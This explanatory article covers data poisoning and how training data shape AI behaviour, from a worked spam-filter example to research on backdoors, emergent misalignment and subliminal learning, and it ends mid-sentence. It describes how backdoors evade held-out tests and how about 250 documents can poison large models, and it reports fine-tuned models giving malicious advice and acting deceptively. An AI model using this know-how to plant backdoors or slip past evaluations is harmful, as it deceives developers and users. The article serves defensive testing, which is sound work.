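# How training data determines the behaviour of learned AI systems, and how to test for data poisoning

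## Learned systems, training data and data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data to alter what an AI system does. Training data are the examples from which a learned system gets its behaviour, such as photographs labelled with what they show, emails that users have sorted into spam and not spam, or trillions of words of text from the web. A developer picks a type of model and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the system without access to its code.

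### Rules and fitted parameters

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, divides AI systems into symbolic and connectionist ones. In symbolic AI, a developer describes the problem in a form that people can read, such as the rules of an expert system or the constraints that a timetable must satisfy. Connectionist AI, also called subsymbolic AI, includes all neural networks and some older methods. Its behaviour is determined by numerical parameters fitted to data, rather than written down by a developer. LeNet-5, a 1998 network that recognises handwritten digits, has about 60,000 parameters, and the language model BERT has about 345 million.

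Suppose a bank uses a symbolic system to screen loan applications. A reviewer can find the line that rejects applicants below a certain income, and can ask who wrote it and why. If the bank uses a neural network instead, the reviewer finds a program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a reason for rejecting an applicant.

The numbers come out of a minimisation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard form for a classifier. The network is a function $F_\Theta$ with parameters $\Theta$. The training set holds $S$ inputs $x_i$, each with a correct label $z_i$, and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output for an input lies from the label. Training looks for

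$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

In practice, developers use heuristic methods to find a good set of parameters rather than the exact minimum. The developer writes $F$, $\mathcal{L}$ and the search procedure, and each training example contributes one term to the sum. An attacker who adds examples adds terms, and the parameters that make the new sum small generally differ from those that made the old sum small.

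The two families overlap. Some systems combine both, and an algorithm can fit a readable decision tree to data. Such a tree is as open to poisoning as any other learned model, but a reviewer might notice an odd branch.

### Ten mails and a spam filter

The effect can be seen even in a very small learned system, such as a spam filter that counts words and is trained on 100 spam mails and 100 legitimate ones. The filter estimates how probable each word is in each kind of mail, and the ratio of the two probabilities (the likelihood ratio) determines how much the word counts for or against a message. Suppose the word "invoice" occurs in 2 of the spam mails and 2 of the legitimate ones.

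The filter uses add-one smoothing, which adds one to the number of mails with the word and one to the number without it, so no estimated probability is zero. The estimate for spam is then (2 + 1) / (100 + 2), or about 0.029. The estimate for legitimate mail is the same, so the ratio is 1 and "invoice" has no effect on the verdict.

Suppose someone then adds ten mails to the training set, all containing "invoice" and labelled "legitimate". The word now occurs in 12 of 110 legitimate mails, so the estimate for legitimate mail rises to (12 + 1) / (110 + 2), about 0.116. The estimate for spam is still 0.029, so the likelihood ratio is now 0.116 / 0.029, or about 3.9, in favour of "legitimate".

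That is enough to get real spam delivered. Starting from even odds, the filter used to give a 75% chance of being spam to a message containing "invoice" whose other words favour spam by 3 to 1. Now "invoice" changes the odds of spam to 3 to 3.9, so the chance drops to about 43%, and a filter that blocks everything above 50% lets the message through. The ten mails make up less than 5% of the training set. Comparing the program's code before and after would show no difference, because only a stored count has changed.

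A filter can instead use hand-written rules, such as one that blocks any mail that mentions an invoice and carries an attachment from an unknown sender. Ten extra mails in the archive would not change that rule. To get the same result, the attacker would have to edit the rule, and the file's change history would record the edit under somebody's name. Spammers can still word their mail to get around hand-written rules, but a reviewer can read a rule and work out which mails it will stop.

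### Where data enter a large model

The spam filter trains once, on one set of emails, whereas large language models go through several rounds of training on quite different material. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST AI 100-2), describes the training sequence OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions.

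In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of raw, low-quality text from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of this text. In fine-tuning, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a small, carefully made set of ideal answers. People then compare answers and mark which they prefer, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those preferences. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model answers prompts that people have written, and training makes it more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

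Training data changes between stages of training, from web pages to model answers to human judgements and prompts. Researchers have demonstrated poisoning in pretraining data, in instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and answers) and in human feedback. A poisoned judgement affects the language model indirectly, by distorting the reward model, which then rewards the wrong behaviour.

Different organisations also tend to carry out the different stages. One company collects text, another pretrains a model on it, and a third downloads the model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand documents of its own. If the third company shows an inspector its whole fine-tuning set, the inspector still sees only a small fraction of the data that shaped the product. Image classifiers are often built in a similar way on a smaller scale. Developers start from a network that somebody else trained on a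 general collection of pictures and retrain part of it for their own task, which is called transfer learning.

### What attackers aim at, and what they can change

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. Removing examples should also count, since a sign-reading system trained without any photographs of stop signs at night will probably read them badly at night. The definition excludes two related kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, the training data are clean and the attacker alters an input to the finished model. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model's parameters directly. This can produce the same bad behaviour as data poisoning, but searching the dataset won't reveal the cause.

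The crudest aim of data poisoning is to make the system worse at everything, so that its owner has to stop using it. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and note that the usual performance measures tend to expose it. The standard check is a held-out test, which measures performance on ordinary examples that the developer kept out of training.

Targeted poisoning instead aims to cause a specific error, such as making a scanner pass one particular piece of malware or making a face recognition system mistake one person for another. Between these two kinds of attack are those that damage performance on a whole subgroup of inputs. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign reader that gets worse only on stop signs. Stop signs are a small fraction of any test set, so the average score barely changes, and a tester notices the damage only by checking the score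 for each type of sign separately.

Backdoor poisoning installs hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular word, pattern or condition, called the trigger, is present in the input. Triggers in the research literature have included a small patch in an image, a pair of sunglasses, a sound mixed into speech and a phrase in a prompt. A chatbot with a backdoor might drop its safety restrictions whenever the trigger phrase occurs. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor requires more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone has to get poisoned examples into the training data and later get the trigger into an input.

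Attackers also differ in what they can change. Some can change only labels. Relabelling existing examples (label flipping) is the simplest form of poisoning, although an attacker may have to relabel a large share of the dataset to reduce overall performance. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the content of examples but not their labels. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as a realistic threat and give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures or another outside process determine its label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors where the attacker also sets the labels. The spam attacker above controlled both content and labels, having written the ten emails and made sure they entered the training data as legitimate.

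A person checking a dataset by eye can spot a flipped label, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat. In clean-label poisoning, the picture of a cat is correctly labelled "cat", so a human checker will approve it. Pretraining text usually has no separate label to check, because the next word in the document serves as the correct answer.

### From spam filters to backdoors

Researchers first tested data poisoning on spam filters. In 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University in Canada, added common English words to the spam on which they trained and tested a filter. Its precision, the share of mails flagged as spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Much of that year's work did not separate evasion from poisoning, which may be why Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading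 network traffic to a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues added spam containing long runs of words from ordinary mail to a filter's training data. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate messages, the reverse of the "invoice" example.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, moved from word counts to a more general kind of classifier, the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. They trained these classifiers on 100 images of handwritten digits, to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0, and then added a single image computed to do as much damage as possible. In their example runs, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%. A random image with a flipped label did much less damage.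 Biggio and colleagues call this a worst case, since their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the whole training set. The training set is also tiny, so one image can have an unusually large effect.

All of these attacks make a system worse in ways that its owner could measure. Gu and colleagues cite a later attack of the same kind, in which poisoning 10% of the data in a collaborative training scheme caused errors on a chosen class 99% of the time. A held-out test would have detected that attack, they note, but it does not detect the one they describe in *BadNets*.

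Their scenario has a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer and gets fitted parameters back. The user doesn't quite trust the trainer, so she runs the model on a private held-out set and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some figure $a^*$. The malicious trainer wants to clear that bar and also wants different outputs wherever the trigger is present. These two wishes do not conflict. If a share $q$ of the held-out examples contains the trigger, then

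measured accuracy = (1 − $q$) × accuracy on clean inputs + $q$ × accuracy on triggered inputs.

An attacker picks a trigger that ordinary inputs rarely contain, so $q$ is zero or close to it, and the second term is negligible. If one image in 10,000 contains the trigger, a backdoor that fires every time lowers accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points. Even the clumsy spam example lowers accuracy only slightly. "Invoice" appears in about 2% of ordinary mail, so a held-out set of 100 spam and 100 legitimate mails would contain about two spam mails with the word. If the filter missed both, measured accuracy would drop by one percentage point.

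A backdoor shows up in the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored system does what the attacker intended. Testers need the trigger to compute this rate, so it is hard to measure for anyone except the researchers who planted the backdoor.

A single network can learn both its intended task and a backdoor that changes its behaviour when a trigger is present. To explain this, Gu and colleagues imagine two networks side by side, one doing the intended task and the other detecting the trigger, with a final layer that lets the second override the first. The trainer can't add a second network, since the user fixed the design, but a network with enough parameters can learn both jobs from poisoned training data. They tested this first on handwritten digits, with a small "x" in the corner of the image as one trigger, and then on American traffic signs. With a yellow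 Post-it note as a trigger, the backdoored sign reader lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. The backdoor also survived when they retrained a backdoored network to recognise Swedish signs, as a customer who had downloaded it in good faith might do. When the trigger was present, the retrained network performed 25% worse on average.

The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process and may change its settings or even choose the parameters by hand. An attacker who can only add examples to a dataset has less control. But Gu and colleagues relied mainly on poisoned training data, so their results are also relevant to this weaker attacker, though less directly.

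### What a security evaluation has to cover

Berghoff and colleagues treat symbolic AI as traditional IT, but argue that connectionist systems have new kinds of vulnerability and so need new kinds of evaluation. In the case of the spam filter, a code review would find that the program counts words and applies smoothing correctly. A penetration test would try the login, the network ports and the interface through which mail arrives, and might find them all secure. Both are worth doing, since an intruder who gets into the training server can poison whatever is on it. But neither would check the stored count for "invoice", which is what the attack changed.

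Reading the parameters would reveal poisoning in a word counter, but it is much less useful for deep neural networks. Berghoff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks on these networks can essentially be detected only from wrong behaviour, and a backdoor causes none until the input contains the trigger. Researchers have since built more tools for examining finished models, but a 2025 review by Vassilev and colleagues found that most were designed for image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.

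An evaluation therefore has to cover where the data came from, who could have changed them, what they contain, and what the trained model does with them. Berghoff and colleagues recommend documenting and cryptographically protecting the datasets, intermediate results and models along the whole supply chain. They acknowledge that a dataset is protected only from the moment the cryptographic protection is applied, so even a trustworthy supplier may have applied it to a dataset that somebody had already poisoned.

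Ordinary labelling errors make poisoning harder to detect. According to figures cited by Berghoff and colleagues, wrong labels can make up as much as 30% of a dataset without any attack, so a mislabelled example is very weak evidence of poisoning. Some systems, such as a spam filter that retrains every night, also keep training on new data after release, so any assurance about them holds only for the version tested.

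## How far training data determines what a system does

Retraining the spam filter without the ten planted mails takes a fraction of a second and shows that they lowered the "invoice" message's estimated chance of being spam by 32 percentage points.

A tester can ask the same thing about any learned system: how would the output on a given input change if the developer removed certain examples and trained the system again? The answer is the counterfactual effect of those examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, define it with a function $f(x; D)$, the outcome of training on a dataset $D$ and then running the trained model on an input $x$. The effect of a set of examples $R$ is

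$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x; D) - f(x; D \setminus R)\big]$$

where $D \setminus R$ is the dataset without $R$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many training runs. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give somewhat different networks.

The definition applies to one input at a time. The ten mails have a large effect on how a message about an invoice is classified and very little effect on a message about a birthday party. A tester can retrain a word counter to measure the effect, but retraining a large neural network once for every suspect example would take far too much computation, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the effect.

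### Estimating the effect without retraining

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. The method calculates how the model would change if one example counted very slightly more in training, then scales the result to estimate the effect of deleting that example.

Let $e$ be a training example (an input with its label), $t$ a test example, $L$ the loss, $n$ the number of training examples and $\hat\Theta$ the fitted parameters. Removing $e$ changes the loss on $t$ by approximately

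$$\frac{1}{n}\;\nabla_\Theta L(t,\hat\Theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\Theta L(e,\hat\Theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_\Theta L(e,\hat\Theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It gives the direction in which a change of parameters would alter that loss fastest, and how fast. If the model already fits the example almost perfectly, the gradient is close to zero, and so is the estimated influence.
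- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss over the whole dataset curves upwards as the parameters move. Its inverse allows a large movement in directions where the other examples barely constrain the parameters, and a small one where they constrain them tightly.
- $\nabla_\Theta L(t,\hat\Theta)$ converts the movement of the parameters into a change of loss on the test example.
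- $1/n$ is there because each example supplies one $n$-th of the average loss.

A positive result means that the example was helping, since the loss on $t$ would be higher without it.

In a model with one parameter, the approximation is close when one record is removed but underestimates the effect of removing many. Suppose a courier firm predicts every delivery time with the average of 100 past deliveries, which is 30 minutes, and one of those deliveries took 80 minutes. With squared error as the loss, the estimated change in the prediction from removing that record is (30 − 80) / 100, or −0.5 minutes, and the true change is −0.505 minutes. If ten deliveries took 80 minutes and the overall average is still 30, the ten estimates add up to −5 minutes, but removing all ten changes the prediction by −5.6. If half of the deliveries average 40 minutes and the other half 20, removing the slow half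 lowers the prediction by 10 minutes, but the estimates add up to a reduction of only 5.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group of training examples can change the parameters a lot, which can make the first-order estimate inaccurate. This error matters because poisoning usually involves a group of examples. The paper adds a second-order correction, which brought the estimates closer to the truth for linear models.

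The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, and that the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Developers often stop training a deep network before it reaches a minimum, and its loss has many low points and some directions that curve downwards. Koh and Liang dealt with this by adding a damping term to the Hessian. When they tried it on a small network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential examples.

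That is a good result for a case where the theory does not strictly apply. But Koh and Liang measured the actual changes by removing an example and continuing training from the existing parameters. Retraining from scratch could end at a different minimum of the loss, which the formula does not account for.

### Predicting a model from its list of examples

Ilyas and colleagues took the expensive route and retrained, on an enormous scale. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and trained 300,000 networks, each on a different random half of the images. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. They then fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, for each test image:

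predicted margin = $w_0$ + the sum of the weights $w_i$ of all training images $i$ that were included

A datamodel's only input is the list of examples in the training set. It does not use their pixels or run the network. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much the presence of example $i$ raises or lowers the margin. The fitting method favours weights of zero, on the assumption that a prediction does not depend on every training image.

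Adding up weights predicted how a network would turn out, although training takes hundreds of steps and there was no obvious reason why this should work. For new random halves of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues then ran a harder test, removing chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images.

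Datamodels can also be used to search for small sets of training images on which a prediction depends. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing some 200 training images, 0.4% of the set, was enough to make networks get the test image wrong. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 was enough. The best of the other search methods, which included influence scores, needed more than 600 to reach the same proportion. Mislabelling training images had a stronger effect than removing them, and 35 false labels could flip the prediction for half of the test images. The training images were chosen specifically for each test image, so these figures do not describe the effect of random damage to a dataset.

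Datamodels are evidence of how closely behaviour depends on data, but they have limits as a tool. They predict the average result of many training runs, which may differ from the behaviour of the particular network a tester has. The method also needs a huge number of runs, which was practical here because each network trained in seconds. And a datamodel has no weight for an example that was never in the pool, so it cannot predict the effect of a new poisoned example.

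### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every CIFAR-10 training image a label picked at random from the ten classes, and left the images and the training procedure unchanged. One picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and another "horse". Since the labels had no relation to the images, there was no general pattern to learn.

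The networks fitted the random labels almost as well as the true ones with the same settings, although the researchers had expected training to fail or at least slow down badly. The accuracies below come from networks trained without data augmentation (randomly altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). Each of these networks fitted more than 99% of its training labels.

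| Network | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 76.1% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 52.4% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 50.5% | 10.6% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks learned the pattern in the remaining true labels and memorised the false ones. Test error rose steadily with the share of false labels.

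The same architecture and training procedure therefore produced either a working classifier or one that does no better than chance, depending only on the labels. A network of this size will usually fit a few thousand false labels along with the true ones, so low training error doesn't show that the labels are right.

AlexNet was an exception to this result. It failed to fit the random labels once weight decay was on, so ordinary training settings can sometimes prevent memorisation. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, a 2020 paper, reports that networks trained on images with random labels still learn properties of the images themselves. This can help or hurt when a developer later trains the same network on a real task.

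### What the data leave open

All four networks in the table fitted the same true labels on the same images perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranges from 51% to 86%. The data determined what the networks did on the training images, but what they did on new images also depended heavily on the architecture. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues from the random-label results that a network that can fit any labelling is not confined to simple rules, so a lack of other ways to fit the training data cannot explain why it does well on new images. Something in the architecture and the training procedure favours some ways of fitting the data over others.

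The training objective also affects what a system does. If a developer penalises blocking legitimate mail more heavily than missing spam, the same 200 mails produce a more permissive filter.

Even with data, architecture and objective fixed, chance affects what a system does. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their seed. Their accuracy on the held-out test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so the test gave no reason to prefer one network over another.

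D'Amour and colleagues then tested the networks on pixelated versions of the images. Average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times that on the ordinary test. A network's score on the ordinary test did little to predict its score on the degraded images. Pairs of networks disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Ten classifiers for eye disease, which differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning, also varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data.

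A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on a held-out test, so the test cannot be used to choose among them. This complicates the search for poisoned data in two ways. First, a strange error in one model may come from the random seed, and a tester who retrains on the same data might never see it again. Second, if a tester removes some suspect examples and retrains once, the change in behaviour combines the effect of removing them with the effect of a new run, so the comparison needs several runs with the examples and several without.

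### Backdoors that come from somewhere else

An attacker can install a backdoor without touching the data by editing the model's parameters directly (model poisoning), altering the training code, or building hidden behaviour into the structure of the network. A search of the dataset will miss all of these backdoors.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) extend integrity beyond the training data to the model's parameters and the infrastructure that trains and runs it. They regard poisoned data as the main route for an attack on the most advanced models and give other routes a lower priority. That ranking is a judgement about what attackers are likely to do, and it gives little reassurance to a tester who has downloaded a model from an unknown supplier, because the supplier may have controlled the code, the parameters and the design.

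### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for. According to the summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and expressed harmful preferences when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions.

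The researchers trained one comparison model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither showed the effect. The teaching examples are the more informative comparison because they also contained insecure code. A reviewer who scanned them and the original insecure-code dataset for security flaws would flag both, and would have no obvious reason to expect only one to make a model give malicious advice about everyday matters.

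The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions used to measure it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected after seeing results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment and found the same effect in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on secure and insecure code, using two random seeds for each model. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect with both seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed, even though the training data was the same.

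Training time also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest of the open models, had acquired 93% of the insecure coding skill by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment until later. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of training for too long. In five of the seven runs that showed misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

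Their main experiments used code, but data on other subjects can have stronger effects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models over 13 fine-tuning datasets and finds that the effect depends on both the model and the dataset. The two newest models were the least susceptible, but susceptibility did not fall steadily from older models to newer ones. Some of the apparent misalignment may have been lost ability.

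Even data that looks sound can cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) made two datasets from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the most upvoted answer to each question and the other with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. This supports Schreiber and Goldstein's decision to compare each insecure-code model with a secure-code model instead of with the original model, since fine-tuning alone can weaken earlier safety training.

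Research on models' internal representations suggests why a model might learn something much broader than its examples. *Follow the Gradient* describes work which found that different fine-tuning sets push models towards a shared internal representation of general misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a similar account, in which fine-tuning uses a representation of character that the model already had. On this view, a model can fit the insecure code by learning either a narrow habit (write unsafe code when asked for code) or a broad one (behave badly in general). Pretraining has made the broad habit easier to learn, so the outcome depends on data that the fine-tuning set doesn't contain.

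### Triggers that are not in the data

Behaviour that a model learns from examples containing a backdoor trigger can also appear without the trigger. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice. Each conversation opened with a trigger in the system message, the instruction that normally comes from whoever runs the chatbot. After training, misaligned answers to general questions depended only weakly on whether the trigger was present. Every training conversation contained the trigger, so none showed the model how to behave without it.

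Other backdoors respond to a narrower range of inputs than expected. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied a backdoor triggered by a citation of one section of a technical standard. The researchers expected it to respond to any reference of that general form, but tests of 42 variants pointed to a narrower pattern. A tester who knew the exact trigger in the training data would have expected too narrow a reaction in the first of these two studies and too broad a reaction in the second.

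*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., December 2025) describes backdoors in which the model arrives at both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, so neither has to occur in the training examples. In the main demonstration, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, like those of the killer Terminator in the first film, which came out that year. It could make this connection because it knew the films from pretraining.

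In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 90 personal details that match Hitler's biography. Each detail, such as a liking for Wagner, was harmless and common enough by itself, but the model combined them and adopted his persona. A search for a repeated phrase or hateful content would find nothing in either dataset. These experiments used small fine-tuning sets designed for the purpose, so they show that such backdoors are possible, but not how often an attacker would succeed with one.

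### Traits that pass through numbers

A reader could, in principle, notice that 90 answers describe Hitler, but in subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training data shows no visible sign of the trait it passes on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the cat more often than it did before fine-tuning.

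*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists studies in which capabilities and backdoors also passed from teacher to student. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version with image classifiers, in which the teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student trains only on random noise, learning to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that have no assigned meaning. It can still pick up some of the teacher's skill without ever seeing a digit or a label.

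In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student picked up the teacher's trait only when both came from the same base model. Their theoretical explanation is that if two networks start from the same parameters, training one to imitate any output of the other tends to make it more like the other in general. Later work traced most of the signal in the number sequences to a few positions where teachers with different traits would pick different numbers. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the effect.

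Nief and colleagues found that the transfer of a preference from a teacher model to a student model through numbers is fragile. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, using LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. Before training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training with the most favourable size of add-on, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system message as the training, but in only 12.9% when there was no system message. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

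Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree on two points. They did get transfer when training all the parameters of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, and they found that a shared base model is not strictly necessary. They varied the training settings over many runs and counted how often a student was more likely than any of the control students to name the teacher's animal. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

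| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians leave out all the runs that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain in the weaker conditions. Transfer between unrelated models occurs, but it is small or absent in a typical run. Data order also matters. When Tang and colleagues paired models with the same starting parameters and pretraining text, but with the text in a different order, the median gain fell from 35.3 to 6.0 points.

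They also tested how much of the preference depends on how often each number appears overall. They had an unbiased model produce the sequences, then replaced its numbers with random draws that matched the biased teacher's frequencies. These sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Counting number frequencies might therefore reveal something odd in some datasets, but the tester would need a clean set for comparison and would still not know which trait the numbers carried.

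### What a tester can take from this

A tester who has the code and the finished model but not the training data lacks a part of the system that can completely change its behaviour. A tester who has the data still needs to test the model, because a dataset's effect also depends on the base model, the seed, the training settings and when training stopped. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to questions about other subjects, so tests should go well beyond the topic of the fine-tuning data. They should use the exact version that the organisation will release, with the system message it will use.

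If another model generated some of the data, the tester should find out which one, what instructions it had and whether it was built from the same base model as the model under test. The tester can't infer any of this from data such as a column of three-digit numbers, and has to rely on records made when the data were generated.

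## How many poisoned examples are needed, and what that means for sampling

Researchers long described the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. For example, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of a pretraining dataset, which is a billion tokens in every trillion. If attacks really need a fixed percentage, larger models have some natural protection, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to get more poisoned text into the dataset.

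If an attack needs a fixed number of documents instead, a larger dataset gives no such protection. It also makes the attack harder to find by inspection, because the same few documents are mixed in with many more clean ones.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computation efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and used three random seeds for every combination, which produced 72 models.

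The backdoor was a denial-of-service attack, meaning that it made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a chatbot drop its safety restrictions, show up only after the model has learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is according to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a probability of 1 in 100. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, they counted the attack as successful, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level.

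With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well even though this percentage fell by a factor of more than 20.

The larger models also had larger datasets. The extra clean data might have weakened the backdoor while the extra parameters made it easier to learn, so the two effects could have cancelled out. The runs with half and double the data are evidence against this for the two smaller model sizes, where a fourfold change in clean data made little difference.

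A second set of experiments held the model fixed. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from a point halfway through its pretraining, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. They also started from three different points, the earliest about a quarter of the way through pretraining and the latest almost at the end. All three models learned the backdoor after four batches consisting entirely of poisoned examples. (A batch is the group of examples that training processes before each update of the parameters.)

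Concentrating the poison in a few batches made it less efficient. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, so ten poisoned examples in one batch would teach it less than ten in separate batches. Documents scattered at random through a huge dataset will usually be far apart.

### Smaller numbers in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused harmful requests, to comply when a trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, they also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

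They fitted a formula to these results, with $n$ for the size of the dataset and $k$ for the number of poisoned examples:

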